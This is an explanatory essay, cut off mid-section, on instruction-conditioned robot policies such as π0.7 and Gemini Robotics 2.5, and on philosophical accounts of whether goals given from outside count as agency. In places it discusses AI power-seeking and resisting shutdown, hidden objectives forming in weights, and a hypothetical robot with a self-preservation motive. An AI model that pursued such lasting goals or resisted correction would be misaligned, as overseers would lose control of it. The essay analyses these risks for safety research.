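# Instruction-conditioned robot policies and whether externally supplied goals count as agency

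## How language-instructed robots work and why their goals are disputed

People direct a language-instructed robot with ordinary sentences instead of code. Someone says "clean the kitchen", and the robot begins putting plates in the sink and wiping the counter, though no programmer has written a routine for that kitchen. Most such robots run on a neural network that takes camera images and a short text, the instruction, as input and outputs movements. Roboticists call the network a policy, their general word for a rule that maps what a machine observes to what it does next.

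People disagree about whether the robot literally wants the plates in the sink or whether that is only a tempting but loose way of describing it. The disagreement bears on AI safety because some of the main reasons for fearing advanced AI concern systems that have goals and keep them. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing how a request leads to the movement of the arm.

### From the request to the motors

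Most current policies of this kind are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Engineers take a vision-language model, already trained on web data to answer questions about pictures, and train it further to output robot movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin et al., 2026) describes a recent VLA from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model has about five billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. About four billion are in the vision-language model, and 860 million are in an "action expert", a smaller network that takes the larger one's internal activations as input and outputs the movements.

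A request for this robot to clean the kitchen covers many minutes of work and doesn't specify what to do first. So a further component, the orchestrator, breaks it into subtask instructions, each for one short step, such as "open the fridge door". The orchestrator can be another model or a person who talks the robot through the job. It also determines whether each step has succeeded and when to start the next.

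The policy then receives a prompt. For π0.7, the prompt contains the overall task ("clean the kitchen") and the current subtask ("open the fridge door"). It also specifies how long the job should take, how good the execution should be on a scale of one to five, and whether it should contain mistakes. At run time, the engineers always ask for a five and no mistakes. The prompt may also include an image of how the scene should soon look, because the words "open the fridge door" don't specify how the gripper should grasp the handle. A separate model generates this image and replaces it whenever the subtask changes or four seconds have passed.

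The policy uses the prompt, recent camera images and the positions of the robot's joints to compute an action chunk, a short run of future movements generated in one pass. A chunk in π0.7 has 50 steps, which is one second of movement for most of the company's robots. Ai and colleagues explain that the robot executes only 15 or 25 of these steps before switching to a new chunk. Each step is a set of target positions, which a simple controller turns into motor commands. Opening the fridge takes many consecutive chunks, all computed with the same subtask instruction. Once the door is open, the orchestrator sends the next subtask, and the prompt no longer mentions the fridge door.

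Some systems do not pass the original request this far down. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe an earlier model from the same company that cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes, working for 10 to 15 minutes at a stretch. There a single network does both jobs. It first outputs a subtask as text and then outputs an action chunk for that subtask:

$$\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}, \hat{\ell} \mid o_t, \ell) = \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \hat{\ell}) \; \pi_\theta(\hat{\ell} \mid o_t, \ell)$$

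Here $\ell$ is the person's request, $\hat{\ell}$ the subtask, $o_t$ what the robot observes at time $t$, and $a_{t:t+H}$ the action chunk. The first factor on the right is the probability of the action chunk, and it does not contain $\ell$. "Clean the kitchen" therefore affects the arm only through a subtask such as "pick up the plate". Whether this network has the goal of a clean kitchen depends on which of its two jobs the question is about, because the request is an input when the network picks the subtask but not when it moves the arm.

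### The training objective

Ai and colleagues give the objective for training a VLA in one line:

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \left[ \log \pi_{\theta}(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t}, \mathcal{C}_t) \right]$$

Put into words, training looks for the parameters that make the recorded movements as probable as possible, given what the robot had observed and what the prompt contained. The symbols are these:

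- $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, also called its weights, and $\max_\theta$ for the search for the values that make the rest of the expression largest.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of recorded robot episodes, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, written as the probability that it assigns to a given movement.
- $a_{t:t+H}$ is the action chunk, from the moment $t$ to $H$ steps later.
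- $o_{t-T:t}$ is the recent history of observations, from $T$ steps ago until now: camera images and joint positions.
- $\mathcal{C}_t$ is the context, meaning everything in the prompt at the moment $t$. This is where the instruction enters.
- The vertical bar means "given", and the logarithm, which rises whenever the probability rises, makes the sums easier to handle.

(The action expert of π0.7 starts from random noise and refines it into a movement in five passes. For a network of that type the engineers maximise an approximation to this quantity, since they cannot compute it exactly.)

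The policy learns by imitating people who steer robots by remote control through tasks such as cleaning a kitchen. Training adjusts the policy's weights until, given the same images and instruction, it assigns high probability to the movements the person made. The training objective does not measure whether the robot completes the task.

That last fact matters less than it may seem to, because the people at the controls were trying to clean kitchens, and a good enough copy of their movements will clean kitchens too. Besides successful demonstrations, the dataset for π0.7 includes failures and the robots' own earlier runs, some of them from models that reinforcement learning (training by reward) had already improved. Labels in $\mathcal{C}_t$ rate how well each episode went, so the engineers can later request a rating of five.

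The difference between the weights $\theta$ and the context $\mathcal{C}_t$ matters for the question of goals. The weights stay fixed while the robot works, but the context changes every time the orchestrator sends a new subtask. A goal is externally supplied if its content comes from $\mathcal{C}_t$ and changes when the instruction changes. It would be an internally held objective if the weights or some memory stored it and it guided action regardless of the current instruction. The formula clearly provides for externally supplied goals. It neither provides for internally held ones nor rules them out, because it constrains only which movements become probable, not how the network arrives at them.

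### From skill lists to two-model systems

Language models were first used in this branch of robotics as planners. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) connected PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, to a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. Their system, SayCan, chose each step from a fixed list of skills such as "find a sponge". For each skill, PaLM estimated the probability that it was a sensible next step towards the request, and a second learned function estimated the probability that the robot would succeed at it from its current position. SayCan multiplied these probabilities, ran the skill with the highest product, added that skill to the text and repeated the process until the highest-scoring option was "done". When told about a spilled drink, the robot found a sponge, picked it up, brought it over and stopped, whereas a language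 model alone might have recommended a vacuum cleaner that the kitchen did not have.

In a replica of the kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence for 84% of 101 requests and carried it out for 74%. When the researchers removed the planner and gave each request directly to the low-level policy, the robot completed none of them. Part of this failure came from the wording of the requests, so it does not by itself show that the planner held the goal and the policy held none. When the researchers replaced each request with the nearest command the policy had learned, the robot completed 60% of the single-step requests but still none of the others, including those that needed many steps.

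*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) removed both the skill list and the planner. It trained vision-language models of up to 55 billion parameters to write movements as text, and introduced the term "vision-language-action model" for them. Each movement was a string of whole numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, one for the gripper, and one to end the episode when the task was complete. Human operators provided the demonstrations by performing more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months with 13 robots in test kitchens (Lee, 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*). Web data added general knowledge. When asked to "move coke can to Taylor Swift", the robot moved the can to a photograph of the singer, who appeared nowhere in the robot data. The model received the same prompt again with each new camera image, perhaps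 dozens of times before the can arrived (Lee, 2026), and this repetition kept the goal in place.

RT-2 was trained on short tasks, such as picking something up or opening a drawer. For longer jobs, researchers have gone back to using a separate planner, which now directs a VLA instead of a fixed list of skills. Byrne and Xia (2025) presented Google's planner in *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*. It is an "embodied reasoning" (ER) model that plans tasks, estimates progress and can call a VLA to do the physical part. Its successor, ER 2, came out in July 2026 together with a new VLA. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* says the two have specialist roles but operate as one system. This description makes it hard to say which of them has the goal.

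### Gemini Robotics 2.5 and the Mercedes-Benz pilot

The newest VLA in this line is Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind released to its robotics partners on November 10, 2026. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced it as the company's most capable VLA. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over the previous baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

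DeepMind has also tried the model in car factories. With Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik, it put Apollo 2 humanoid robots on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Their job was kitting, which means taking loose metal brackets out of a bin in the order the line needs them and placing each in the right container. The robots succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). As in the kitchen example, the ER model tracked the workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

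The pilot is a proof of concept. The Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) pointed out the day after the launch that DeepMind did not disclose how many trials the figure is based on, how long they lasted or how fast the line was running. If the figure held up over thousands of brackets, it would show that the pair of models does the job very reliably, but it would leave open whether either model has sorting brackets as a goal of its own.

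### What the dispute is about

The argument that capable AI will seek power by default is roughly that almost any lasting goal is easier for a system to achieve with more resources, and harder if someone switches the system off or gives it a different goal. A capable enough system will therefore tend to gather resources and resist interference, even if nobody trained it to do either. The argument depends heavily on the goal lasting, because a system whose goal lapses in five seconds has almost no reason to prepare for next week.

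On one view, the argument does not apply to the kitchen robot, because its policy has no goals in the relevant sense. Each goal comes from outside and expires within seconds. When "close the fridge door" replaces "open the fridge door", a policy that follows its instructions starts producing the movements for closing, and nothing in the system still acts to keep the door open. This view has considerable merit, though "within seconds" fits some designs better than others. In π0.5, the part of the computation that moves the arm receives only the subtask, but in π0.7 the words "clean the kitchen" can stay in the prompt for the whole job.

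The opposing view has two largely separate versions. One is about what agency is, and holds that competently pursuing a goal is agency, no matter who supplied the goal or how briefly it lasts. A locksmith who opens a stranger's door, for example, is pursuing a goal the stranger set, but is still considered an agent. Someone can accept this view and still deny that the robot is dangerous in the way the power-seeking argument describes, because this definition of agency does not require the goals to last.

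The other version is that lasting objectives may form in the weights during training without anyone noticing, or at least that this can't be ruled out. Some recent results show that the instruction controls these policies less completely than the simple account suggests. In the experiments in *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), the scene stayed the same while the instruction asked for a different object in plain view. Every policy tested still went mostly for the object it associated with the scene. Something other than the current instruction was steering the arm, but it need not have been an objective. A habit of reaching for the usual object would produce the same movements, and telling the two apart takes further tests.

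Refusal raises the same uncertainty. A person with aims of their own can decline a request. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) traces robot policies' failure to decline to imitation training, which pairs every input with some demonstrated action. The resulting policy outputs an action chunk even when the instruction is empty or names something the robot cannot act on. One can read this as a sign that the policy has no stake in what it does, and also worry that the robot may start a task nobody requested.

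The dispute over these robots' goals involves three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is whose goal it is. When a person asks for a clean kitchen, that could become the robot's own goal, or it could remain the person's goal, with the robot as the means. The second is how long the goal lasts. An action chunk governs the arm for about half a second, a subtask instruction to open a door lasts until the door is open, and a request lasts perhaps a quarter of an hour, while the weights stay the same across requests until someone retrains the network. The third is where the goal is located, which could be the prompt, the orchestrator, the policy's memory or its weights. A person can remove a goal in the prompt by changing a line of text, but a goal in the weights stays in place when the instruction changes. As long as that goal happens to agree with what people ask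 for, the robot's behaviour gives them no reason to look for it.

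## Whether a goal given by someone else can be the robot's own

When someone tells a robot to pick up a cup, the person supplies the goal and can replace it by typing "put the cup down". The goal therefore seems to belong to the person, with the robot only carrying it out. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, draws this inference for AI in general, arguing that agency requires an intention of one's own and that AI systems, which get their "intentions" from outside, are therefore complex tools without agency.

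The argument has two steps: a goal that comes from someone else is not the robot's own, and a robot without a goal of its own is not an agent. Both steps are open to challenge. Some writers accept that the goal is not the robot's own but still call the robot an agent. Others deny that it is an agent, but for reasons that have little to do with who gave the instruction.

### Agents with goals on loan

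In computer science, *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) gives a very permissive definition of an agent. It defines an object as anything with perceivable features and a set of actions it can perform, and an agent as an object with at least one goal, meaning a state of affairs to be achieved in the environment. The object need not represent the goal or be intelligent. The paper's main example is a coffee cup. An unused cup on a table is just an object. Once someone fills it with coffee, it is that person's agent for storing coffee. If it is placed upside down on a stack of papers, it is an agent for holding the papers in place. A robot without a goal is also just an object, because it can only move at random. It becomes an agent when it has a goal, such as the paper's example of picking up a cup.

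On this definition the robot is an agent, and so is the cup when it holds coffee. Luck and d'Inverno accept this. They claim only that the cup satisfies a goal, not that it has one, and they appeal to the dictionary's second sense of "agent", one who acts for another. Tollon, discussing a classification by Johnson and Noorman, calls this surrogate agency and finds it unproblematic. The idea is hard to object to, but it means only that someone is using the thing. Luck and d'Inverno recognize that the robot actively changes its surroundings and the cup doesn't, but their definition of an agent doesn't depend on this difference.

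Luck and d'Inverno call an agent autonomous only if it also has motivations, which are desires or preferences that can generate goals. Greed, for instance, describes no particular state of the world, but it can produce the goal of robbing a bank. They imagine a factory robot with motivations of achievement (fitting tyres to cars), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). It usually generates goals of attaching tyres, but it generates the goal of recharging when its power runs low and the goal of pausing when it is about to overheat.

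A robot that only runs a policy on the instruction "pick up the cup" has no such motivations, as far as its design shows. But the standard for autonomy is lower than the word suggests. A robot vacuum cleaner that stops cleaning to return to its dock nearly meets it, since its battery rule can be described as a preference that generates a goal. Luck and d'Inverno introduce motivations to stop a regress in which every agent gets its goals from another agent, since some agent must have goals that it got from nobody. Motivations stop that regress, but this leaves open where the motivations themselves came from. The tyre robot's presumably came from its engineers.

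### Receiving a goal and adopting one

In a second paper, *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* (1995), Luck and d'Inverno describe how a goal passes from one party to another. Agents without motivations, which they call server-agents, simply receive it. If an office-mate is using a cup as a paperweight, one can take the cup and pour coffee into it, and though the office-mate may have something to say about this, the cup does not. With an autonomous agent one has to negotiate. It takes on a set of goals $g$ only if nothing else it could pursue would serve its motivations better:

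$$\mu(M, G, g) \;\geq\; \mu(M, G, h) \quad \text{for every } h \subseteq B$$

Here $M$ is the agent's set of motivations, $G$ is the set of goals it already has, $B$ is the set of goals it knows about, and $\mu$ is a number measuring how much a set of goals would serve its motivations.

A waiter whose manager tells him to pick up a cup has no interest in the cup, but he wants his wages, and picking up cups is the best way to get them while he is on shift. He might leave if the restaurant next door made him a better offer. The formula is too strict for most people, who will do someone a favour without checking that it beats every alternative, but it does identify a difference between the waiter and the robot. The waiter can weigh the instruction against other things he wants, which a server-agent cannot do because its $M$ is empty.

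In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, the psychologist Cristiano Castelfranchi (1995) drew a closely related distinction between executive and motivational autonomy. He treats autonomy as relational, meaning that a system is autonomous from something, such as stimuli or other agents. An agent has executive autonomy if it is free to choose the means to a goal that someone else has set. It has motivational autonomy if it has goals of its own and uses them to decide whether to adopt the goals of others. Such an agent takes on another's goal because doing so serves a goal it already has, which Castelfranchi calls self-interested goal adoption.

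The robot has a good deal of executive autonomy. Nobody tells it whether to grasp the cup by the handle or the rim, or what path the hand should take. The amount varies with the design. In π0.7, for example, generated images in the prompt determine some of the means, so the policy chooses less. The robot shows no sign of motivational autonomy. Castelfranchi describes a "double filter" that protects an agent's beliefs and its goals from outside influence. Promises and threats can change what someone does, though he observes that they cannot change what someone believes. They have no effect on the robot, because they work only on something that already wants or fears something.

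### What the robot's behaviour can establish

The philosopher Daniel Dennett ties having goals to prediction. To take what he calls the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as having beliefs and desires that guide its actions. *Decomposing Agency* summarises the idea as thinking of a thing as an agent if this makes it easier to predict. We can test this on the robot by sliding the cup ten centimetres to the left while the arm is reaching for it. Someone who assumes that the robot is trying to grasp the cup will predict that the hand turns left, while someone who has only a recording of the previous reach will predict that it closes where the cup used to be. If the hand keeps following the cup, assuming the goal gives the better prediction, and on Dennett's view nothing more has to be true inside the network for the robot to have that goal.

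This test doesn't depend on who set the goal, but the observer does need to know the instruction. If a cup and a sponge are side by side on the counter and the policy follows instructions, the observer can't tell from the scene alone which one the robot will reach for. On this view, the goal therefore belongs to the robot together with the instruction in its prompt, for as long as the instruction stays there.

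Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, accepts Dennett's test as a minimum standard for goal-directedness. A pocket calculator fails the test because it doesn't keep seeking out or maintaining any state, while a chess program can pass because the goal "capture the opponent's queen" can be a good guide to its moves. Dung treats goal-directedness as one of five dimensions of agency, along with autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, and argues that it is often pointless to ask which of two systems has more agency overall.

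Among these dimensions, the robot scores well on efficacy, the power to affect the world without help, though less well when a person stands by to correct it. It scores badly on autonomy, which for Dung begins with the ability to start behaving without someone's prompt. (A policy that moves the arm even when the instruction is empty would score better here than one that stays still.) Planning requires a learned sensitivity to the fact that a step can be worth taking for what it makes possible later, and it is unclear how much of this a policy learns from imitation. Intentionality is the most demanding dimension. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons of its own if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, endorsing or revising them. Nothing in the robot's design provides for that. The robot's profile is nearly the opposite of that of people with locked-in syndrome, who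 can move little more than their eyes but who, Dung remarks, are agents on every dimension except efficacy.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, developed his criteria to find out which AI systems might try to gain power. He objects that Dennett's stance works only when the observer already has a fair idea of the goals a thing is likely to have. That is true of a chess program but not of a neural network with a trillion parameters. His own criteria therefore concern how the system thinks, and each is a matter of degree:

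- self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world;
- planning: it considers many possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones;
- consequentialism: it chooses among them by the value of their outcomes;
- scale: its choices respond to effects that are far away in space or time;
- coherence: it is unified in carrying out the plan it judges best;
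- flexibility: it adapts the plan when circumstances change.

By these criteria, a satnav that reroutes drivers around congestion is consequentialist to a limited extent. The robot may not meet the criteria much better. It shows some flexibility by adapting when the cup moves, but the instruction "pick up the cup" gives it no reason to respond to anything beyond the table and the next few seconds. The criteria do not include who supplied the goal, and Ngo even allows for a highly agentic AI whose goal is to stay subordinate to humans. He does distinguish the objective that designers selected a system to do well at from the system's own goals. A policy could meet its designers' objective by being excellent at picking up cups on request without having that as a goal of its own.

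*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) also defines agency without reference to the source of the goal. On its definition, agency depends only on the ability to model what would happen if one acted in various ways. A policy that turns images and text directly into movements may lack this ability. The image generator attached to π0.7 comes closer, but it produces a picture of one desired outcome and does not compare the results of different actions.

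### Why training history matters to Butlin

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that two robots could make the same movements and still differ in agency. He builds on Fred Dretske, who held that behaviour is action when learning has connected it to an internal state because of what that state indicates. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition, but so does AlexNet, a network that labels photographs. Its training linked an internal pattern that occurs with pictures of pandas to the output "panda", yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

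Butlin's remedy is to require learning that is sensitive to instrumental value, the value an action has because of what it makes possible later. Say a bottle stands in front of the cup. Moving the bottle does not lift the cup, so a system that gets a reward only for lifting the cup earns nothing at that point. It can still learn to move the bottle. In Q-learning, one common form of reinforcement learning, the system keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and after each action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

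$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

where $R$ is the reward it has just received, $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards, and $Q(s', a')$ its estimate for the best action in the new situation $s'$. Moving the bottle gives $R = 0$ but leads to a situation where the cup is within reach. If the estimate for that situation is high enough, the expression is positive and the estimate for moving the bottle rises. Credit for the cup passes back to the bottle.

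Supervised learning supplies the correct output for each input separately, so the learning process has no information about what an output leads to. Butlin argues that a supervised system would not be an agent even if it copied a reinforcement learner so well that nobody could tell them apart, because instrumental value would explain the copy's behaviour only in so far as it explained the data that the system copied.

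This applies to a policy that learned by imitation. The person at the controls moved the bottle to reach the cup, but the policy moves it because people did so in recordings of similar scenes. π0.7 also learned from the runs of reward-trained models, so it is partly the kind of copy Butlin has in mind. If he is right, a robot that learned from demonstrations is not an agent, but one that learned the same movements from reward is. The reward-trained robot remains an agent even if engineers later freeze its weights, because what matters is how its dispositions arose.

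This result is awkward for anyone who wants to know what the robot will do next, since by assumption the two do the same thing. Butlin accepts such consequences. He grants that a "swampman", a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp, would not at first be an agent. In return, he gets a standard of success that belongs to the system as a whole and does not depend on an observer's interpretation. However, that standard is more reward over the episode, and the cup matters only because the reward depends on it.

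In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that a reinforcement learner that searches ahead with a model of its environment can reasonably count as acting for reasons. Dung is not persuaded. He argues that calculating which action has the best outcome is a form of goal-directedness, but does not include the ability to reflect on a reason and reject it.

### One network, many goal-pursuers

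These disagreements are partly about which thing is supposed to be the agent. Researchers call a policy goal-conditioned when it takes a goal as one of its inputs. It is a single function,

$$\pi : \mathcal{O} \times \mathcal{G} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A}), \qquad \pi_g(a \mid o) = \pi(a \mid o, g)$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of possible observations, $\mathcal{G}$ the set of goals that one can put in the prompt, and $\Delta(\mathcal{A})$ the set of probability distributions over actions. Hold $g$ fixed at "pick up the cup", and what remains is a function $\pi_g$ from observations to actions that tends to get the cup into the air. Hold it fixed at "put the cup down", and the same weights give a different function, which from the same observation does the reverse. The network amounts to a whole family of goal-pursuers, one for each $g$.

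If the agent is $\pi_g$, it has a definite goal but lasts only until that goal changes. Luck and d'Inverno's formalism treats agents this way. Its action-selection function takes the agent's goals as its first input and is defined only for the goals the agent currently has. Those goals stay constant for as long as the agent exists. If they change, a different agent takes its place, as when a cup used to hold pens is emptied and filled with coffee. A robot that picks up a cup and then puts it in the sink would be two agents in succession, made from one object. This may be a strange way to count, but it reflects the fact that the second agent need not be trying to keep the cup in the air. With π0.7, the successive agents would share part of their goal, because the overall task stays in $g$ when the subtask changes.

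If the agent is the whole function $\pi$, it has no goal concerning cups. Its goal could be described as doing whatever the instruction says, but a system with that goal would have reason to care which instructions it got. It might prefer easy ones, or hold on to the one it was about to fulfil. The formula gives no reason to expect this, because $g$ is an input and the policy may have learned only what to do once it has one. Training that rewarded the system for influencing its instructions could produce such preferences. Until there is evidence of them, saying that the system "wants to obey" adds nothing to a description of what it does under each instruction.

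When Butlin says an artificial system could be an agent, he means a particular implementation, not the algorithm. A hundred robots can run copies of the same weights, one lifting a cup and another wiping a counter, and on this view each running system is a separate candidate for agency.

None of these options gives the robot motivations, and it helps to write down what they would add. Let $\ell_t$ be what someone asks for at time $t$, and $m$ whatever the system wants independently of being asked:

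$$g_t = F(m, o_t, \ell_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid o_t, g_t)$$

$F$ determines which goal the system actually pursues, and $\sim$ means that the action is a sample from the policy's distribution. On the simple account of how the robot works, its $F$ just returns $\ell_t$. The waiter's $F$ usually returns $\ell_t$ too, so a good waiter and a good robot can look very similar. They differ only when the waiter's $F$ would return something else, such as when the manager asks the waiter to serve coffee in a dirty cup. Hours of willing service are therefore weak evidence that $m$ is absent.

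### Goals that come from staying alive

Some philosophers and biologists reject the whole approach. Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that only living things set their own goals, because only they manufacture themselves. A cell makes its own proteins and lipids, assembles them, and regulates the conditions under which the assembly works. Its basic goal is to keep doing this, and no one gave it that goal. On this view, a bacterium swimming up a nutrient gradient is an agent in a way that no algorithm is. Jaeger grants that algorithms can have purposes and select from a range of tasks, but holds that their goals always come from outside, however indirectly, even when the algorithm controls a robot's body.

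The robot fails this test because it doesn't make its own motors and stops if nobody charges it. Jaeger can also answer the objection that evolution gave organisms their goals, by arguing that a cell's goal of continuing to exist consists in what the cell does now, whatever its ancestors did. The view is less helpful to AI safety researchers, because a machine that gathered resources and resisted being switched off would cause the same trouble whether or not it could make its own parts.

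Some accounts loosen this requirement. *Desire homuncularism* starts from Terrence Deacon's idea that real purposes arise in systems that keep themselves going through active work by their parts, rather than merely resisting change as a rock does. It describes this functionally, so a machine could in principle qualify. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) drop life as a criterion and ask whether anything is up to the system. It is up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. A Mars rover does impressive things by itself, but humans prescribe whether and how it explores. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also require an agent's actions to reflect what that individual has learned and experienced over time.

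The cup robot does better than their rover on the "how", since no human prescribed the path of its hand, but worse on individual history. Two robots with the same weights, body, prompt and recent images have the same tendencies, regardless of what each was doing last week. Memory could change this, but in the design described so far, the robot's grip reflects the experience in a dataset and hardly any of its own.

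### Waiters, soldiers and sheepdogs

If a goal from outside cannot be one's own, that applies to people too. The waiter takes his goals from his manager, and the locksmith takes his from a stranger, yet both are agents. One can reply that the waiter took the job for the money, so he has a further goal that is his own, and the robot has nothing of the kind. This is a good reply, but it abandons Rehak's argument, because the difference between waiter and robot now depends on the further goal, regardless of who gave the instruction.

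Soldiers are a harder case because a conscript may never have agreed to serve and can be severely punished for refusing an order. Courts nevertheless hold soldiers responsible for carrying out plainly unlawful orders, which would make little sense if a soldier had nothing to weigh an order against. Drill, however, trains soldiers to drop to the ground at a shout without weighing anything, and in that moment a soldier is similar to the robot.

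The waiter's further goal also comes from outside him. He wants money partly so he can eat, and he did not choose to get hungry. His hunger is a product of natural selection, and his parents and schools shaped many of his other wants. If a goal that came from outside him could not be his own, he would have hardly any goals of his own.

Shepherds bred border collies to round up sheep for the shepherds' benefit, yet the urge to herd is the dog's own. Collies kept as pets may even herd children. This is a problem for any rule that says a goal is not one's own if another agent instilled it to serve that agent's purposes. Such a rule might exempt goals that come from evolution, since evolution is not an agent, but it would wrongly exclude the collie's urge to herd. A command such as "lie down" gives the dog a borrowed goal that the next whistle cancels, while the urge to herd is there before the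 command and remains afterwards.

In some ways, the collie is a better comparison for the robot than the waiter. An objective that formed in a policy's weights during training would be like the collie's urge to herd. It would have come from outside, through the training data, but would be no less the robot's own. Rehak's argument therefore cannot rule out such an objective in advance.

### Who can call the goal off

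In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) classifies agents by who has authority over them rather than by where their goals come from. To count as an agent at all, a system must have, at least in part, perception, intent, constraint, feedback, and what Ferreira calls affective-conative inference, meaning that it weighs what matters in the present situation and why. An agent is delegated if someone holds a mandate over it, which is a revocable authorisation to act on their behalf. If nobody does, it is autonomous, wherever its goals came from.

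The person who asked for the cup can withdraw the robot's mandate, so the robot is a delegated agent if it meets the minimum conditions for agency. It has perception and feedback, and the instruction can stand in for intent. It is doubtful that the robot weighs what matters, because a policy that produces movements for any prompt does not seem to weigh anything. The policy and orchestrator together may meet this condition better.

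Ferreira also separates the mandate from ownership. A customer may hold the mandate while the vendor keeps the robot running and can switch it off. This helps with a worry behind Rehak's argument, that calling machines agents draws attention away from the companies that deploy them for their own purposes. Calling the robot a delegated agent raises the question of whose delegate it is. But we can't infer what is happening in the robot from this classification. If a company were the only holder of the mandate and ceased to exist while the robot's hand was still reaching for the cup, the robot would change from a delegated agent to an autonomous one without any change in its weights, prompt or movements. Ferreira's theory suits questions about who has to answer for the robot, but it doesn't settle whether the cup is the robot's own goal.

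### Three senses of "own"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "own". Calling a goal the robot's own can mean that the goal originated with the robot, that it currently controls the robot's behaviour, or that the robot has a standing reason to accept or refuse it.

If a goal is an agent's own only when it originates with that agent, then "pick up the cup" is not the robot's own goal. But by that standard, a person's hunger and a collie's urge to herd are not their own either, so little follows from the fact that the robot's goal came from someone else.

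A goal is one's own in the sense of present control if it now organises one's behaviour and nobody else is choosing the movements. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give a test that fits this sense, and the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* explain it with a marionette. A marionette can move just as a person would, but the puppeteer's beliefs and desires about its movements explain every one of them. On this test, a system has a mind only if no one else's mind explains all its behaviour in this way. A robot arm is a marionette while a person steers it by remote control to record a demonstration. When the policy runs the same arm, the person's request explains why the hand goes for the cup, but nobody had any belief about the angle of the wrist. So the goal can be the robot's own in this sense, to the extent that the instruction governs what the arm does.

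A standing reason is a reason the system already has, apart from the instruction, for accepting or rejecting it. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man in a state that makes him turn on every radio he comes across. The man sees nothing good in doing this and seems to have no reason to do it. According to the slides, Butlin has used this case to argue that representing a goal is not enough for desiring it. For him, a desire has to play a part in practical reasoning and come about through processes that tend to make one's desires fit together. The robot with the cup looks much like Quinn's man. Its goal is written in plain text and steers the arm, but has no known connection to anything else the robot cares about.

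A refusal alone would not show that a robot has a standing reason. Engineers can train a policy to stop when the prompt mentions knives, and stopping would then be just another response to an input. Evidence of a standing reason would have to show the same concern affecting the robot's behavior under many different instructions, including ones its engineers did not anticipate in training. This is also the sense of "own" that matters most for the power-seeking argument, which depends on lasting goals.

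Accounts that require only use or present control count the robot as an agent. Those that require a particular history, a self-maintaining body or reasons the robot can reflect on do not, at least if it was trained only by imitation.

| Account | Is the robot an agent when it picks up the cup? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Luck and d'Inverno | Yes, a server-agent | It becomes a mere object if it serves no goal, and an autonomous agent if motivations generate its goals |
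| Dennett | Yes, if the goal helps to predict its movements | The arm ignores the instruction or fails to follow the cup |
| Ngo | Only slightly | It chooses among long plans by their distant effects |
| Dung | In some respects, above all efficacy | It starts acting unprompted, plans, or reflects on its reasons |
| Butlin | No, if it only learned to imitate | Reward over whole episodes shapes what it does |
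| van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | Probably not | What it does comes to depend on its own experience |
| Jaeger | No | It manufactures and maintains itself as an organism does |
| Ferreira | A delegated agent, if it weighs what matters | It becomes autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it |

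## How much the instruction controls what the robot does

A high success rate does not show that the instruction determines what the arm does. Suppose that in every training episode with a certain table in view, people asked for the ketchup. A policy can then succeed every time without using the instruction, because the table alone identifies the task.

Researchers can separate the two possibilities with an instruction swap. They keep the scene fixed, give the robot a different instruction that it could follow just as well there, and check whether its behaviour changes to match. Some policies still perform the task paired with that scene in training. This scene-driven default is the most obvious candidate for something in the robot that competes with its instructions.

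### Asking for a different object

*Encoded but Not in Control* reports instruction swaps with four policies. π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 are VLAs. FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models, related policies that also learn to predict how the camera images will change. All four had been fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller dataset, using demonstrations from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

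The main test used ten LIBERO scenes, each with six grocery items and a basket. In the demonstrations, the robot always puts the same item in the basket in a given scene, such as the ketchup in one and the milk in another. The researchers set up the ketchup scene and gave the instruction "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". The milk was visible and within reach, and the policies had learned to handle it in another scene. The researchers ran a similar test on real robots with the two VLAs, using six scenes.

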